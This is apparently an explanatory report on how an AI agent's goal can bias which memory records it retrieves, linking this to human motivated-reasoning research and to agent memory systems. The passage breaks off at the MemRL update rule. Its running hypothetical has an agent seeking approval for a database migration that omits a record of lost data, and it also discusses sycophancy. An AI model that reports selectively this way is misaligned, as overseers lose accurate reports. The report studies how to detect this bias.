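# Goal-conditioned memory retrieval and motivated reasoning in AI agents

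## What are goal-conditioned retrieval and motivated reasoning?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as search, code and files. Many agents keep notes from past work and look some of them up before they act. This retrieval is goal-conditioned when the agent's current goal helps decide which notes it retrieves. Motivated reasoning, a term from psychology, is reasoning biased towards a conclusion the reasoner wants to be true. The two may be connected, because an agent whose goal favours one answer may retrieve mostly evidence for that answer.

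Suppose a company plans to move its billing software to a new database system. A manager tells an agent to get the migration approved, and the approval form asks whether the new system is reliable. Over several months, the agent has saved notes on trial runs. Many went cleanly, but one lost data when the network dropped, and another became very slow under load. The agent searches its notes and retrieves a few. If they all describe clean runs, it will write that the new system is reliable. That is a fair conclusion from the notes it retrieved, but it leaves out the lost data, even though nobody told the agent to hide it.

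### The memory cycle

A language model reads only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and carries nothing over to the next session unless some other part of the program saves it. The saved notes make up the agent's memory store. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, describes their use as a loop of writing, managing and reading. The agent records what happened, a management step merges duplicates and deletes what seems useless, and a later step reads some of the records back. The agent then acts, and the results give it something new to write. In Du's notation:

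$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ (such as a user's message or a tool's output), $M_t$ is the memory store and $g_t$ is the active goal. $R$ reads from the store. The policy $\pi$, in practice the language model, turns the input, the retrieved records and the goal into an action $a_t$. $U$ then updates the store using environmental feedback $o_t$ and any reward-like signal $r_t$.

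Inside $R$ sits the retriever, the component that scores records against a query and returns the highest-scoring few. The usual kind is a dense retriever. It relies on embeddings: a separate model converts each record into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The query goes through the same conversion. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the query's list $q$ and the record's list $d$:

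$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. In top-k selection, the retriever sorts the records by score and returns the first $k$, where $k$ is a small number that the developer usually sets.

The formula has no term for whether a record is true, current or decisive. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), which compares agent memory with the brain's, calls similarity search the dominant method and identifies its working assumption that relevance and similarity of meaning are the same. The two often differ, and Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" The agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question. Under top-k selection, a record in place $k+1$ has no more influence on the answer than a deleted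 one. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "functional forgetting" for records that remain in the store but rank too low to be retrieved.

Much of this machinery comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish RAG from agent memory by the source of the text. Classical RAG searches a fixed collection that somebody else maintains, while an agent's memory builds up from its own actions and the feedback on them. They concede that the boundary has blurred, since many systems now do some of both.

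The difference in origin matters for the migration agent because it wrote its own store, so its goal at the time may have shaped what it wrote down. *Interpreting at Write Time* (2026) compared several ways of writing notes for an agent with standing goals and found that stores written for different goals led to measurably different answers.

Investigators can also list every record in a store of this kind. Hu and colleagues describe the most common form of agent memory as separate units that people can inspect and edit from outside the model. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, the model Claude saves notes as files in a directory, views the list of files and opens the ones it chooses, without using embeddings. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from. An investigator can therefore compare the records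 an agent retrieved with those it could have retrieved, which nobody can do with a person's memory, though the list won't include anything the agent never wrote down.

### Putting the goal into the retriever

In the first equation above, the goal goes to the policy and nowhere else. $R$ works from the store and the input. Two agents with identical stores and inputs but opposite goals would get identical records, and could differ only in what they did with them. Goal-conditioned retrieval makes one change:

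$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t, g_t),\; g_t)$$

The goal now acts twice, once on which records come back and once on how the agent uses them.

Goal-conditioned retrieval is an ordinary technique. In the general model in Hu and colleagues, the retrieval step takes the store, the current observation and the task specification, which can include a description of the goal. Du lists the current subgoal as a useful extra signal when the raw input makes a poor query. Among recent systems, *MemCo* (2026) scores records partly by how well they fit the goal, and the method in *Goal-Oriented Reasoning for RAG-based Memory in Conversational Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) breaks a user's question into subgoals and searches for each.

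A goal can also influence retrieval without anyone designing the system that way. If the input $x_t$ is the manager's message "get this migration approved", the goal is part of the query even under the original equation. In a file-based store like Anthropic's, the model's instructions are in its context window when it chooses which files to open, so the goal can influence the choice even though no code passes it to a search function.

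### Task goals, accuracy goals and directional goals

A task goal is something the agent is trying to get done. Psychologists who study reasoning instead classify goals by what kind of conclusion the reasoner wants to reach. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), an influential article in the field, distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda argued that both kinds of goal influence which beliefs and strategies people use on a problem. In her account, people with an accuracy goal use the ones they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones most likely to yield the conclusion they want.

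A task can give an agent an accuracy goal, a directional goal, or hardly any stake in what it concludes. An agent told to "convert these configuration files to the new format" has little reason to prefer one belief over another. "Find out whether the new system is reliable" sets an accuracy goal. "Get the migration approved" sets a directional goal even though it doesn't mention reliability, because concluding that the system is reliable moves the task forward and concluding that it is unreliable blocks it. "Stake" here means only that one conclusion would advance what the agent is trying to do, and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings about it.

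An agent may have a stake both in being accurate and in reaching a particular conclusion. A manager could ask it to get a form approved and also insist that every statement on the form be correct. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats these goals as varying separately in people, so someone can badly want the right answer and also badly want it to be yes. Some psychologists call all reasoning motivated, since it always serves some goal. This report follows the paper in using the narrower and more usual sense, in which directional goals outweigh accuracy goals and bias the result.

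### Confirmation bias and sycophancy

Two other biases can produce the same one-sided answer. In the migration case, the agent may have started with no opinion about the new system. Its conclusion leans towards "reliable" because approval depends on that finding, so this may be motivated reasoning.

Confirmation bias does not require such a stake. It means favouring evidence for a hypothesis one already holds, whether or not one wants it to be true. Suppose an agent is looking for the cause of an outage and suspects early on that a security certificate expired. It searches its notes for past certificate failures, finds a few and stops looking. The agent gains nothing if the certificate is at fault, but it favours that explanation because it thought of it first. Du describes a longer-lasting case, in which an agent wrongly concludes that an approach always fails, never tries it again, and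 so never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Sycophancy means siding with the user's views at the expense of accuracy. Suppose an engineer tells an agent, "I've tested the new system for weeks and it's rock solid, don't you agree?" The agent can see the note about lost data, but agrees without mentioning it. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions that must all hold: the user gives a cue, the model's response shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response less grounded in evidence or less likely to correct the user. An omission can be enough, even if the response contains no false statement. If the engineer had voiced no opinion, the pressure to agree should weaken, but in the migration case approval would still depend on the answer even if nobody had voiced an opinion about the system.

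Most real cases are less clear-cut than these examples. Li and colleagues count an implied preference as a cue, so an instruction from a manager who plainly hopes for a yes might qualify, and the migration agent could then be both sycophantic and motivated. Motivated reasoning and confirmation bias are also hard to separate in people. Hutmacher and colleagues describe this problem in political partisans, who tend to want their existing beliefs to be true, so either explanation fits a biased judgment.

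In research on language models, the term "confirmation bias" can also cover deference to the user. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), for example, defines it as a model's tendency to amplify the framing or presuppositions of the user's prompt, and includes sycophancy under the term. When a paper reports confirmation bias, it therefore helps to check what the experimenters varied.

### From relevance to a conclusion

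An agent has to use its goal when searching memory, or it would fill its context window with unrelated records. Using a goal in retrieval is therefore not a fault in itself, but it is hard to say when selecting records for relevance becomes selecting them to support a conclusion.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that retrieval should serve the decision at hand, because fit with the overall task is too coarse a standard. An agent that is planning may need a reusable procedure, while one that is verifying something may need evidence that tests its tentative conclusion. Answering the reliability question on the form is a verification task, so a goal-conditioned retriever should return the note about lost data. The problem arises if the retriever instead scores records by whether they will help get the migration approved. It could then rank a failed trial below a clean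 one because the failure looks like an obstacle to approval, even though both trials are equally relevant to reliability.

That suggests, as a working criterion, that retrieval selects for a conclusion when the goal makes one record more likely to be retrieved than another, even though both are equally relevant to the question and differ only in which answer they support.

A directional goal does not always have this effect. The migration's reviewers may well ask about failed trials, so an agent that wants their approval has reason to look those up and prepare an answer. Designers can also try to separate a memory's relevance to the task from the conclusion it supports. *Memory as Belief* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to adapt past experiences to the current task while keeping the result "answer-neutral", and to turn lessons from failures into warnings. But the prompt applies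 to memories that another component has already selected, so it cannot recover a record that the component did not select.

An invented example shows how much selection alone can change a conclusion. Suppose the store holds twelve equally relevant records of independent trials, six clean and six failed. The agent starts at even odds that the new system meets the company's standard, and each clean trial doubles the odds while each failure halves them. All twelve records together would leave the odds even, but the retriever returns only four. If it picked four at random, all of them would be clean only about 3 times in 100. If the goal raises the scores of clean trials so that they rank first, all four are clean every time, and the odds rise to $2^4$, or 16 to 1, which makes the agent 94 per cent confident that the system meets the standard.

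After retrieval, the agent can read the four records correctly, give each its proper weight and multiply without error. But it does not know that clean trials come first. If it did, it would learn from those four only that the store holds at least four clean trials, which could easily be true of a poor system as well. Kunda described the same problem in people, who search memory for beliefs that could support the conclusion they want and do not realise that they are using only part of what they know. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall more past successes than failures and feel justified in being optimistic. According to one proposal, which Hutmacher and colleagues report as contested, wishes cannot affect the final step of updating a belief, and any bias must enter earlier, while people select and evaluate information.

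A reviewer could check every line of the migration agent's written reasoning and find no false statement. To find the slant, the reviewer would have to list all the records in the memory store and read the eight that the agent did not retrieve.

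## Do people selectively remember what suits their goals?

People's goals affect what they recall, but psychologists disagree about how much of this comes from wanting a particular conclusion. The evidence is strongest for task goals. Someone who reads about a house with burglary in mind remembers different details from someone who is thinking of buying it. The evidence that people selectively recall information that supports a conclusion they want is more mixed, and the average effect seems to be small.

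Much of this research starts from Kunda's 1990 account of biased memory search. She proposed that people with a directional goal, meaning a particular conclusion they want to reach, search memory for evidence that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They may combine what they find into new beliefs, but if they cannot find enough support, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. What they already know therefore limits how far the goal can shift their beliefs.

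Kunda found signs of this limit in older experiments on attitude change. In a 1959 study by Festinger and Carlsmith, experimenters induced people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable and exciting. The participants later rated the task at only 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5. In another experiment, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it than a comparison group, but still opposed it. Kunda inferred that people in both experiments had consulted their old attitudes and retrieved a convenient part of them. She acknowledged that this evidence is indirect, because the experimenters measured people's final attitudes, not what they remembered.

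### Recall after a change of task

Anderson and Pichert looked at memory directly in *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective* (1977; published as a journal article in 1978). Thirty-nine students had two minutes to read a 373-word story about two boys who skip school and go to one boy's home. Some read it as a burglar would, others as a possible home buyer. The story mentioned a coin collection and a colour television, which matter to a burglar, and a leaky roof and a damp basement, which matter to a buyer. The students spent twelve minutes on a vocabulary test and then wrote down everything they could remember. After a short puzzle, half switched to the other perspective, and everyone wrote the story down again.

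Students who switched perspective recalled a further 7.1 per cent of the details that had just become important, while students who kept their perspective recalled 2.9 per cent less of the details that remained unimportant to them. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small in absolute terms. The researchers had picked out 15 details that mattered mainly to a burglar and 13 that mattered mainly to a buyer, so a gain of 7.1 per cent is about one detail per person.

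A student who recalled even one additional detail after the perspective changed must have stored it while reading, because nobody showed the story again. The original perspective may well have influenced what students noticed, but that cannot explain why they later recalled a detail they had failed to recall at first. Something about retrieval must have changed too.

Anderson and Pichert ran a second experiment to check whether students had instead remembered the detail all along and left it out as unimportant. All 16 students switched perspective and were then interviewed. Of the 12 who answered on this point, nine insisted that they had written down everything they could remember the first time. Seven students described using the new perspective as a plan for searching their memory. One who had switched to the home buyer's perspective imagined going through the house looking for faults,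 and remembered the damp basement while thinking about an upstairs bedroom. Others said that details just "popped" into their heads.

After the switch in the second experiment, students gained 10 per cent of the newly important details but lost 21 per cent of those that no longer mattered. The loss is weaker evidence about memory than the gain, because a few students said that on the second attempt they wrote down only what suited the new perspective. The experiment also had no comparison group that kept its original perspective.

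The basic result has held up, within limits. According to the teaching site InThinking, Borland and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1987 with a longer story and 214 psychology students in Melbourne. ThinkIB's *Anderson and Pitchert (1978)* reports that their findings supported the original. Baillet and Keenan (1986), in *The role of encoding and retrieval processes in the recall of text*, had people recall three stories from one perspective and then again from another, either immediately or a week later. The change of perspective altered recall only in the immediate group, possibly because people forget details that were unimportant to them sooner than the rest, so little is left for a new perspective to recover after a week. Anderson and Pichert had seen such uneven forgetting over a week in earlier work.

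The burglar and home-buyer perspectives are task goals. A student imagining a burglary has no stake in whether the house is worth robbing, and the details differ in relevance, since a leaky roof matters less to a burglar than to a home-buyer. The experiment therefore shows that a goal can influence what people retrieve and that details they fail to retrieve may still be in memory, but not that people favour evidence for one answer over evidence against it.

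Snyder and Cantor (1979), in *Testing hypotheses about other people*, addressed that question more directly. Participants read a long account of a week in the life of a woman named Jane. Two days later, some judged whether she would suit the rather extraverted job of selling property, and others whether she would suit the rather introverted job of research librarian. Before judging, they reported every fact from the account that they considered relevant. They reported more facts suggesting that Jane suited the job than facts suggesting that she didn't. They also judged her better suited to the job they had considered than to the other one.

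Participants in this experiment had nothing to gain from Jane getting the job. They had a task goal, to test a hypothesis the experimenters had given them, and the slant in their answers looks more like confirmation bias than motivated reasoning. They learned which job to consider only after reading about Jane, so the goal could not have affected what they noticed while reading.

The hypothesis could have affected what participants chose to report, however. In a third experiment, Snyder and Cantor asked participants to set up the hypothesis and define the task themselves, and they defined it mainly as collecting confirming evidence. Participants in the earlier experiments may have remembered that Jane also did things very unlike a librarian, but left them out because they thought they were being asked for signs of a librarian.

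### Recall that suits a wish

In 1990, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong studied directional goals, in which people prefer one answer over another, by changing which personality trait people wanted to have. As Kunda describes the experiments, the researchers led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them to recall times when they had behaved in an introverted or extraverted way. Those led to value introversion were more likely to recall an introverted memory first and recalled more introverted memories overall. In another experiment, such participants were also quicker to recall introverted memories and slower to recall extraverted ones.

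These memories came from the participants' own lives, long before the experimenters gave them a reason to prefer one trait, so the preference must have acted at recall. When the researchers selected extraverts and introverts in advance, both groups described themselves as more extraverted if they had learned that extraversion was beneficial. But the effect was limited, because the extraverts always saw themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts saw themselves.

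Part of this may have an explanation that doesn't involve motives. In an earlier experiment of the same type, participants came up with theories about why a trait helps people succeed academically. Doing that for introversion requires thinking about introversion, which might bring memories of being introverted to mind even without any wish to be introverted. Kunda noted that critics in the 1970s had raised this problem for the whole field, arguing that they could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without mentioning motives.

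Another difficulty is that people may work out what they probably did without remembering it. Kunda cites a 1981 experiment by Ross, McFarland and Fletcher in which participants heard that brushing their teeth was either good or bad for their health. Those who heard it was bad reported brushing less often recently. They might have searched their memories selectively, or reasoned that someone with their new opinion of toothbrushing would not do it much.

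Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) designed the experiments in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* with this problem in mind. Across five experiments, 3,190 people each made five decisions about how to split money with anonymous partners. They later took a surprise memory test on how much they had given on average, and were paid for accuracy. In all but the first experiment, participants first stated what they considered a fair amount to give.

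People who then gave less than their own standard remembered giving more than they had. In the second experiment, run in a laboratory, the standardised difference between remembered and actual giving was 0.54 among these 69 people, a moderate effect. In the third, run online, it was 0.30 among 143 such people. People who had met their own standard showed almost no bias, even if they had given little and thought that was fair.

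When participants who gave more than their own standard of fairness misremembered the amount, their errors went in either direction about equally often. If forgetful participants were just guessing from their idea of fairness, this group should have remembered giving less. In the last experiment, Carlson and colleagues removed the motive by requiring each participant to make the same decisions as somebody in the previous experiment and telling them they bore no responsibility for those decisions. The bias disappeared, although the amounts to remember were the same.

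This study provides the strongest evidence, among those covered here, that a wish caused the error. But in the third experiment, only 64 of the 143 people who had this motive, because they had fallen short of their own standard, misremembered their giving. And since participants reported only a single average, the results don't show whether they recalled their generous decisions more readily than their stingy ones or remembered all five inaccurately. Selective retrieval would leave the underlying memories intact, while inaccurate memories would be more like false entries in an agent's notes.

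People may forget unwelcome information over time. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave people positive or negative feedback about their performance on a test. Positive feedback had a lasting effect on their beliefs about their performance, while negative feedback lowered those beliefs at first but its effect faded. The online appendix reports no detectable difference between beliefs measured immediately and 15 minutes later, so the fading seems to take longer than that. After a month, people also recalled positive feedback better than negative feedback. The directional goal here is the wish to have done well, which participants already had when they entered the study.

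Zimmermann found that paying people for accurate beliefs reduced the bias, but other experiments suggest that payment does not reliably eliminate it. Carlson and colleagues tightened the payment rule in their third experiment so that an error of even one percentage point reduced the payment, and people still remembered being more generous than they had been. *Motivated Memory in Economics* (Amelio and Zimmermann, 2023) reviews a related experiment by Saucet and Villeval, in which participants chose between selfish and altruistic ways of splitting money and had to recall the amounts after an eight-minute break. They remembered the amounts better after an altruistic choice than after a selfish one, but not when a computer had made the choices. Payment for accuracy increased correct recall only for the altruistic choices, which people had no reason to forget.

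### How one memory can crowd out another

Kunda's account describes a biased search but barely explains why counter-evidence would not come to mind once the search has begun. Memory research suggests two possible mechanisms, neither of which requires people to avoid unwelcome facts deliberately.

In retrieval-induced forgetting, recalling some items makes related items harder to recall later. Liu, Kent and Briscoe (2021), in *Self-protecting motivation, indexed by self-threat, modifies retrieval-induced-forgetting*, describe the standard experiment. People learn lists from several categories, such as fruits and vegetables. They then practise recalling half of the fruits and none of the vegetables. On a final test they remember the practised fruits best, but they remember the other fruits worse than the vegetables, although they practised neither.

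The usual explanation is inhibition. When someone tries to recall "apple", the mind suppresses other fruits that compete with it, but not vegetables, which don't compete. By the same logic, a manager who keeps recalling a new system's successful trials could find its failed trials harder to remember. A directional goal might determine which trials the manager recalls first, and ordinary forgetting would then make the others harder to recall.

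The evidence is less clear on whether a motive also strengthens the forgetting itself. Liu and colleagues had Chinese students learn about a Chinese and a Japanese job applicant and practise recalling the negative traits of one of them. The students then had trouble recalling positive traits. For the Japanese applicant, this effect was larger in a second experiment, in which the students first received a below-average score on an unrelated task, a mild threat to self-esteem. But this result compares two separate experiments. The researchers also measured forgetting against memory for practised traits, so better recall of the negative traits could have increased the measured effect. An earlier study by Pica and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues discuss, found that threatening feedback reduced the forgetting effect when people practised the negative traits of someone from a stigmatised group.

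The other mechanism depends on the order in which people question their memory. In 2007, the decision researchers Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed query theory, according to which people judge what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions. Answering the earlier questions interferes with recall for the later ones, so people tend to remember more reasons for the side they consider first.

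Johnson and colleagues applied query theory to a well-known puzzle. People who have just been given a mug typically ask at least twice as much to give it up as other people would accept instead of a mug. The researchers propose that owners first think of reasons to keep the mug, while the others first think of reasons to take the money. When they had people consider the reasons in the opposite order, the price difference could disappear. On this account, a person's role determines which reasons they look for first, and that order affects what they remember. If query theory is right, an easy remedy is to look for counter-evidence before looking for support.

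### How large is the effect?

A few successful experiments cannot establish how much selective recall matters in general. A 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Eagly and colleagues found that, on average, people remember information that agrees with their attitudes better than information that conflicts with them. Hutmacher and colleagues stress that the effect was small and varied considerably between studies. They add that more recent evidence suggests selective retrieval often plays no prominent role in biased judgment.

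The average effect may be small because a preference can either weaken or strengthen memory. Someone who likes a politician might want to forget the politician's wrongdoing, or might remember it very well to have an excuse ready when somebody brings it up. Hutmacher and colleagues count both as possible signs of motivated reasoning. If some people forget the wrongdoing and others remember it especially well, the two effects would partly cancel out in a meta-analysis, even if both were strong.

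This could be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. If better and worse memory for counter-evidence both count in its favour, neither result can count against it. A fair test would have to predict the direction beforehand, for example from whether people expect to defend their view to someone who disagrees. Hutmacher and colleagues accept that, for this reason, the memory results do not allow clear conclusions. They consider the clearest form of motivated reasoning to be biased evaluation, in which people judge the same evidence more favourably when they like what it implies.

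They also describe several open questions. People can avoid unwelcome information, fail to retrieve it, or retrieve it and explain it away. Researchers often cannot tell which of these produced a given biased judgment or how they interacted. It is also hard to separate what people want to be true from what they already believed. This problem affects any comparison based on existing attitudes, because a person's attitudes usually come with years of related knowledge that could make agreeable facts easier to remember.

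Together, the experiments are strong evidence that wanting a particular answer can affect what people remember under some conditions, particularly when their view of themselves is at stake. But the meta-analysis indicates that selective recall is not a large or dependable source of bias, so knowing only what answer someone wants is not enough to predict with much confidence what they will remember.

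### When similarity and motive combine

Part of the variation may come from the situation in which people try to remember. People recall past events more easily when something in the present resembles those events, whether or not they want a particular answer. Maier and Quint (2025), in *The Interaction of Memory Imperfections*, tested how this tendency combines with motive.

In the main experiment, 291 people followed the share prices of ten fictional companies. Some, chosen at random, profited when prices rose, and the others profited when prices fell. The same rules generated the prices for both groups, so the groups differed only in whether a rise was good or bad news. Three days later, participants saw one more price movement for each company and then had to recall how many rises and falls there had been. They earned more for accurate answers.

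Maier and Quint measured the slant in recall as

$$(\hat{u} - \hat{d}) - (u - d)$$

where $u$ and $d$ are the actual numbers of rises and falls, and $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{d}$ are the numbers a participant recalled. A positive value means that the participant remembered a rosier price history than the real one. People who profited from rises had higher values on average than people who profited from falls. The researchers counted only cases in which participants could state the correct price shortly after seeing the movements, which makes early inattention an unlikely explanation.

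The study used stories and pictures to make some rises and falls resemble earlier ones. For half of the companies, every rise came with the same story and picture, and every fall came with another, so a new rise would remind participants of earlier rises. For the other companies, each movement had its own story. Repeating the stories strengthened the effect of motive on recall. Repetition shifted recall towards what suited the participant's interest, even when the story was a reminder of movements that went against it.

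This happened only among people whom Maier and Quint classed as making little effort to remember. They argue that quick, intuitive recall leaves more room for error, and that people tend to make the errors they like. But they inferred effort from the gap between the total number of movements a participant recalled and the true total, so "low effort" could just mean poor memory. The groups were also small, with about 60 people in each comparison.

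Maier and Quint also estimated that memory errors distorted participants' beliefs about the companies roughly as much as errors in drawing conclusions from the evidence did. This doesn't conflict with the small effect in the 1999 meta-analysis, because Maier and Quint's estimate covers every kind of memory error, including plain forgetting and movements that participants invented, and motive explains only part of that total.

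The result is relevant to AI agents because a dense retriever also selects records by their similarity to the query. If an agent's goal influences the wording of a query, retrieval could favor records that suit the goal, even without any separate mechanism favoring them.

### What a machine version would have to share

To do something comparable, an AI agent would have to retrieve different records from the same memory store when its goal changed. It should also retrieve, under another goal, the records it had passed over, which would show that they were in the store and that it could find them. The human experiments meet these conditions to different degrees.

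| Experiment | What the researchers varied or compared | Kind of goal | When the goal took effect | Did the same people recall again under a new goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Pichert | Burglar's or home buyer's perspective | Task goal | Before reading, then switched | Yes |
| Snyder and Cantor | Which job Jane might suit | Task goal | After reading | No |
| Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong | Which trait seemed desirable | Directional goal | After the events | No |
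| Zimmermann | Positive or negative feedback | Directional goal | Before the feedback | No |
| Carlson and colleagues | Responsibility for the decisions | Directional goal | Before the decisions | No |
| Maier and Quint | Profit from rises or from falls | Directional goal | Before the price movements | No |

None of these experiments shows recovery after a change of directional goal. Anderson and Pichert showed it for a task goal, but the details that came back had also become more relevant. A test with an agent could avoid this by changing the answer its goal favours but not the question. The migration agent from the previous section could search its notes on the new database system once with the goal of getting the move approved and once with the goal of getting it rejected. The form would ask about reliability both times, so the note about lost data would be equally relevant. If the agent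 retrieved the note only when its goal was rejection, that would resemble selective recall as Kunda meant it.

If people have a goal from the start, it may affect what they notice and store, so a later difference in recall could come from either storage or retrieval. The same problem arises with an agent that writes its own notes. To isolate retrieval, the agent would have to search the same fixed set of notes under both goals, and those notes would have to be written before either goal was set.

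Some of the difficulties in the human studies would be easier to handle with AI agents. Anderson and Pichert had to rely on students' own reports of whether they had held anything back. With an agent, an investigator can check the search log to see whether it never retrieved the note about lost data or retrieved it and left it out of the answer. Baillet and Keenan found no shift in recall after a week's delay, but an agent's unread notes do not fade, so an investigator could change the goal months later and still see whether the agent recovers the missing note, provided that nothing has deleted or rewritten it.

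## How can a goal tilt what an agent retrieves?

An agent's goal can affect how it words its queries, how it decides whether a record fits the task, how it plans the search and how it ranks the results. Developers have built systems that use goals at each of these points, and they report that their agents finish more tasks or answer more questions correctly. They designed and tested these systems for task goals and accuracy goals, so we have to infer from the mechanisms what a directional goal, such as getting a database migration approved, might do.

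Ranking by past reward deserves the closest look, because it can favour welcome records even when the query is neutral.

### The wording of the query

The migration agent could search its notes for "trial runs of the new database system" or for "evidence that the new database system is ready for approval". The same trials are relevant to both queries, but the wording can change how a dense retriever ranks them.

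Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for a text's topic and one for how favourable the text is. A note on a clean trial might be (0.9, 0.4) and a note on a failed trial (0.9, −0.4). A neutral query at (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with both notes. A hopeful query at (0.9, 0.4) has a similarity of 1.00 with the clean trial and 0.67 with the failed one. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, and no single one measures favourableness. Experiments would have to show how strongly real embedding models respond to such differences, but to the extent that they do, a hopeful query will tend to retrieve favourable notes.

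A goal can also generate a series of queries. GOAL-MEM, the system in *Goal-Oriented Reasoning for RAG-based Memory in Conversational Agentic LLM Systems*, treats the user's question as a statement to complete and works backwards to the facts that would complete it. In the paper's example, a user liked the cafe she visited last week and wants to know which drink to try next. The model turns this into three conditions: she likes a certain flavour, a drink contains it, and that cafe serves the drink. Each condition becomes a query. A record counts only if it agrees with what the system has already settled, so once the flavour is matcha, the system rejects a match that would make it strawberry. If a condition remains unmet, the model looks for other facts that would establish it or tries a new set of conditions. The search ends when every condition is met or the system reaches a set limit.

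This works well for choosing a drink but is riskier for a yes-or-no question. If the migration agent states its goal as "the new system is reliable", the same procedure would look for facts that could make the statement true, such as a trial that finished without errors, but not for facts that would make it false. One clean trial might be enough to end the search before the note about lost data came up. An agent could reduce the risk by running the procedure again on the statement "the new system is unreliable".

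### Matching the task and filling gaps

MemGuide is a memory system for assistants that book, order or play things for the same person over many sessions. *Bridging the Long-Term Gap* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented it under an earlier name, the Memory-Active Policy. It stores each past session as a description of what the user wanted, with questions and answers about the details. When a new request arrives, a language model describes the user's current intent, and an embedding model finds past sessions with similar intents. The language model then works out which detail is still missing. A smaller model estimates how likely each stored answer is to help complete the task, and the system combines this estimate with the original retrieval score to choose the best five.

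In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Drive" again. MemGuide finds the missing detail that the user plays it on the bedroom speaker. A standard search of the same history leads the assistant to ask about concert tickets instead.

With GPT-4o-mini, MemGuide completed 99 per cent of tasks, compared with 88 per cent when the model received the full history. The average number of turns fell from 6.03 to 3.19. Better retrieval explains only part of this, since MemGuide also goes back to the user to correct missing or wrong details. The effect of the filter and the clean-up step that follows it is clearer in a comparison with a strong standard retriever, where the two steps raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the task details from 41 to 74 per cent.

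For the migration agent, the missing details are the blank fields on the approval form, so the filter has the same slants and gaps as the form. The note about lost data fits a field labeled "Results of trial runs" as well as a note about a clean trial does, but the clean trial is a better fit for "Evidence of reliability". If no field covers network failures, the filter could discard the note about lost data because it doesn't help complete the form, even though it matters a great deal for judging whether the system is reliable.

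The clean-up step removes the stored questions and passes on only the answers. That does no harm when the answer is "bedroom speaker". But if the question was about a ten-minute trial with almost no traffic, "yes, it ran cleanly" is much weaker evidence than it appears, and the agent would no longer see the question.

### Planning the search

In *SimpleMem* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), the model plans the search before running it. It uses the user's question and the conversation so far to write three queries: one for a dense retriever, one for an exact keyword search, and one that filters records by labels such as dates or entity types. The model also judges how complex the question is, which determines how many records to fetch, from 3 for a simple lookup to 20 for a complex question. SimpleMem then merges the results and removes duplicates.

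On LoCoMo, a benchmark with 1,986 questions about long conversations, SimpleMem with GPT-4.1-mini scored 43.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. Mem0, another memory system, scored 34.2 and used almost twice as much retrieved text. Some of this advantage probably comes from how SimpleMem compresses its records, so the result doesn't show how much planning alone helps.

A directional goal in the conversation could affect both the model's queries and the number of records it retrieves. If the model treats reliability as a simple question, it may fetch three records and miss every failed trial. If it treats the question as complex and requests 20, it will retrieve every record in a store of twelve, so the ranking won't matter. Filtering by label can do more damage than a poor ranking, because a filter for trials marked "passed" removes every failure.

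Merging the lists offers some protection, since a failed trial needs to appear on only one of them. But the same model writes all three queries with the same goal in its context window, so all three may be biased in the same direction.

An agent's rule for when to stop searching can also tilt what it retrieves. SimpleMem decides how many records to fetch before it has seen any of them, whereas GOAL-MEM stops once it has what it needs. An agent that stops as soon as it finds enough support can end its search at a clean trial, which it couldn't do if it had committed to reading 20 records.

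### Ranking by past reward

Similarity scores show which records resemble the current task but not which ones have helped. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, address this by giving every record a utility score, which estimates how much using the record has helped on past tasks. A record in MemRL has three parts:

- the intent, which is the request the agent was working on;
- the experience, which describes what the agent did or learned;
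- the utility, written $Q$.

When a new task arrives, MemRL compares its embedding with those of the stored intents. It discards records below a similarity threshold and keeps at most five or ten of the rest, depending on the benchmark. This filter depends only on what the agent was asked to do, not on how the attempt turned out. If two trials of the database began with identical requests, their records both pass or both fail, even if one trial ran cleanly and the other lost data.

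MemRL then ranks the remaining candidates by a combined score:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\widehat{Q}$$

The hats indicate z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the average. This puts similarity and utility on the same scale. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, where only similarity counts, to 1, where only utility counts. Zhang and colleagues use 0.5. The three or five records with the highest scores go into the model's context window.

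After the task, the environment returns a reward $r$ between −1 and 1, for example according to whether the agent's code passed its tests. MemRL updates the utility of each record it retrieved:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$$

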